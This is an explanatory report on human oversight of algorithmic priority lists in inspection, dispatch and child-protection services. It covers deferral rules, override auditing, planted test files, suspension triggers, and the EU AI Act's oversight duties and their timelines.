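Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for systems that decide, case by case, whether to use the model's answer or pass the case to a person. The simplest version passes on cases where the model's confidence is low. A fuller version also estimates how well the person would do, and passes her the case if

P(expert right) − P(model right) > cost of her time

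where the cost is a fraction of what is at stake. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and her time costs a tenth of the stake, she should get the case only if she has more than an 80% chance. The method addresses both errors, because it keeps people away from cases where their overrides tend to do harm and gives them more time for the rest.

In the Swedish ambulance trial, letting dispatchers decide only the low-confidence situations would have saved them some effort, but the choices would have been no better than if they had always followed the mark.

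The model's confidence is a poor guide to which files need expert review when inspectors have information the model lacks. A model may rate the building ranked 640th as safe with high confidence because its file is clean, and would therefore never refer it to the inspector who has the tenant's letter. The department could instead select files for which it has received information the model didn't use. Suppose there are letters for 30% of the hazardous sites below the cut-off and 5% of the non-hazardous ones. Inspectors would then read about 53 files a month, 9 of them for hazardous sites. This would take 18 hours, and if reading them still reveals half of the hazards, each hazard found would take about 4 hours. Reading all 900 files would take 20 hours per hazard found.

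A clerk can pick out the files that contain letters, but a system that predicts when an expert will be right needs records of her past decisions and how they turned out. Those records cover only the sites someone visited, and they go out of date as staff leave or improve. An expert who receives only unusual cases may also lose practice with ordinary ones. None of the field trials used a model to decide who should handle a case, so the benefits of doing this in daily work are unknown.

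### Recording why, and what happened next

Most services could start reviewing overrides quickly. When an inspector replaces a site on the list, she records which site she dropped and why. Months later, someone compares the hazards found at the sites she chose with those found at the sites she dropped. This can reveal both needless overrides and good ones that the department should encourage.

The department has to visit some of the dropped sites to compare them with the inspectors' picks. Suppose inspectors swap 20 listed sites a month for their own picks, and colleagues visit a random five of the dropped sites each month. After a year, the department can compare 240 picks with 60 dropped sites. If 40% of the picks and 30% of the dropped sites are hazardous, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points. A year's records from the whole department are therefore barely enough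 to judge its overrides, and one inspector's records would be far too few.

Inspectors' reasons for departing from the list may be more useful than the total. If they find hazards at 35% of the sites they choose because of letters, but at only 8% of those they choose because the building looks shabby, the department can tell them to act on letters and to stop replacing listed sites with shabby ones. It can also add letters to the model's data, as long as it tells inspectors, who would otherwise count them twice.

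Inspectors should also give a reason on the form in a random sample of cases where they followed the list, so that the form doesn't discourage good overrides. Reviewers must also avoid punishing inspectors for bad luck, since 60% of even very good picks will turn out clean.

### Approval and second readers

A supervisor's approval is meant to stop needless overrides, but whether it helps depends on what the supervisor can tell from the request. Suppose an inspector finds 2 more hazards by making 20 swaps, because 40% of her picks are hazardous. A supervisor who refuses half of her swaps at random cuts that gain to 1. If only 15% of her picks are hazardous, the same supervisor reduces her loss from 3 hazards to 1.5. Recognising the better swaps would do more good, but supervisors usually know less about the site than the inspector does and see the same score.

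Requiring approval for overrides also makes overriding harder, so staff may stop asking, as may have happened with Allegheny County's mandatory flags. A service worried about over-reliance could also have supervisors check a random sample of decisions that followed the list.

A second reader can catch hazards that the first misses. If two inspectors read a file independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting a hazard, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will spot it. On the earlier figures, the second reading has an expected benefit of 20 minutes, which is also how long it takes. If the second inspector skims the file because a colleague has already read it, or both skim it because the site ranks low, the benefit is smaller and the second reading isn't worthwhile.

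There is little evidence that groups resist automation bias. Pilots flying in crews still made the errors they made alone. Colorado's child-protection teams made good use of a score, but teams also discussed the families in the comparison group, so the trial doesn't show whether discussion helped. Having each person write down a view before the meeting would at least show how often they disagreed.

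### Planting known errors

Managers can plant errors, as the experimenters did, to train staff or check their routine work. In training, inspectors would work through old cases in which the list was wrong and then learn what they had missed. In routine work, the department would add a few invented files to the bottom of the list, each with clear evidence of a hazard, and remove them before anyone drove to the address. Other invented files should contain worrying letters about clean sites, so that inspectors can't pass the check by acting on every letter.

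Planted files measure omission errors directly, and they may also give inspectors more reason to read. In the earlier example, the inspector bore only a quarter of the loss from a missed hazard, so reading a file took 20 minutes but was worth only 10 minutes to her. About 15 of the 900 low-ranked files contain a hazard she could spot. If catching a planted error mattered as much to her as catching a real one, adding 16 planted files would raise the value of reading each file to 20 minutes. Reading the planted files would take about five hours a month, and someone would also have to write them.

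Planting errors makes sense only if the department wants its inspectors to read the files. If the model were so accurate that only 1% of low-ranked sites were hazardous, planted errors would push staff into checks that weren't worth the effort. Staff should also be told that the department uses invented files, because finding out by accident could damage their trust in both the list and their managers. Dispatchers and child-protection workers would need separate practice sessions, because a fake case could divert help from a real person.

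Training has a mixed record. Telling pilots to verify what the automation was doing didn't remove their errors. Among students, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which planted files are meant to catch. Practice on planted errors might work better, but no trial has tested it with a priority list.

### When to suspend the model

Some model faults are too large to correct through individual overrides. A suspension rule sets out in advance what evidence would lead the department to stop using the model, who makes that decision, and how staff will choose cases in the meantime. The rule is meant to keep people from assuming that someone else will act.

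A drop in the hit rate on listed sites can give early warning of a fault. If inspectors make 100 visits a month and the true rate is 30%, they would find 19 or fewer hazards in less than 1% of months. If a fault halved the rate to 15%, they would find 19 or fewer in about 89% of months. An alert set at 19 or fewer would therefore catch such a fault quickly and cause few false alarms.

It could easily miss a fault that pushes dangerous sites down the list while other sites take their places. Random visits can detect such a fault, but slowly. If the share of hazardous sites below the cut-off doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%, inspectors would find about 8 hazards in a year's random visits instead of 4. But they would find 8 or more in about one year in twenty even without a fault, and in only a little over half of years with one.

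Checking the model's inputs is much faster. Some scores in Allegheny County were based on faulty data. If 10% of a model's scores had this problem, a monthly comparison of 50 files with the data the model received would have a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one error.

A supplier's accuracy figures cannot replace these checks. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The evaluators could count the misses because those patients became ill in hospital. An inspection department needs random visits to count the cases its priority list misses.

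Even that result doesn't settle whether a hospital should have switched the model off. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases by alerting on 18% of patients, while alerts for a random 18% would have caught 18% of cases. The right comparison is with whatever staff would do without the model, such as following a manual rule that puts certain categories first. Johnson and Zhang (2022), as described by Liu and colleagues, call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Flint's low hit rate without its model suggests that a department should choose a fallback before it needs one. For restaurant inspections, ranking restaurants by average past violations might be enough, since it performed about as well as the complex algorithm.

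### The legal duty in Europe

The European Union's AI Act will make some human oversight compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Providers, who supply the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article has no similar provision about people who reject good advice.

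The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has other duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This is in effect a legal suspension rule, but each service still has to decide what evidence would give it reason to act. The six-month minimum for logs would be too short for the yearly comparisons described above.

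Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, but the experiments with pilots suggest that awareness may not reduce the bias much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can warn users in the manual, but the service deploying the system decides how many cases users handle and whether to blame them for a wrong override.

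The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An ambulance service that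 adopted a model in November 2027 might therefore have nearly three years to comply.

Annex III covers some field services and leaves out others. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page and its *Essential Services* page give examples:

| Use of the system | High-risk under these headings? |
|---|---|
| Scoring the danger to a victim of domestic violence | Yes |
| Scoring a detained person's risk of reoffending | Yes |
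| Ranking emergency calls or deciding where to send help | Yes |
| Deciding who gets limited home-care hours first | Yes |
| Flagging benefit claims for a fraud investigation | Yes |
| Recommending where to station crews during a wildfire | Yes |
| Forecasting floods or the spread of a wildfire | No |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen, without scoring individuals | No |
| Choosing which customs consignments to check | No |

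A high-risk system stays in that class even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission includes in the class software that checks emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker, which closely resembles the Copenhagen system. VioGén performs the task in the first row, but it applies fixed weights without machine learning, so Spain could argue that it isn't an AI system. Child-protection scores are also hard to classify, because they predict harm to a person but the agency using them isn't a police force. A list that ranks restaurants or warehouses would probably fall outside the high-risk class because it scores places, and the hypothetical department might then have none of these duties.

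A system that only prepares the file may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must still review the relevant information. A service that gave its staff a summary of a family's history instead of a score might therefore avoid these rules, though staff could also rely too much on a summary.

The classifications could still change. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

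### Whether oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. If staff can't reliably catch a tool's errors, having them oversee it makes it look safer than it is. Instead of defending the tool, officials can say that a person makes every decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

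Spain's VioGén supports the objection, since the officer officially makes the final decision but is not allowed to lower the risk level. More generally, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research in which people over-relied on algorithms even though they kept formal authority over the decision.

Human oversight can work, but a service can't assume that its own staff will do it well. Overrides helped in Allegheny, where workers often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, and in Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the tool would have. These people had their own information and the authority to act on it. Other overrides did harm, including those by most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied.

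The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. If workers correct a tool's worst errors, the service's results may look good enough that nobody asks whether it needs the tool.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises Green's proposal to use institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. The hypothetical department might have to show, with planted files and a few months of random visits, that its inspectors find more hazards with the list than without it. The city council would then decide whether to allow the list.

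Ji adds that most work on oversight focuses on the person using the system and neglects the person it affects. That person may know that a score is wrong. Luz, the Spanish woman whose risk level rose to extreme after she worked with a lawyer, had information that the officers lacked. The AI Act will require many deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. This gives them a chance to object only if they can find out what the score is based on and someone has time to listen.

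Reviewing a good tool before it is used delays its benefits. If Flint had spent a year evaluating its model before using it, crews would probably have dug up far more safe pipes that year. A council could reduce the delay by approving a trial on part of the list, with the approval expiring on a set date unless the department has published the results.
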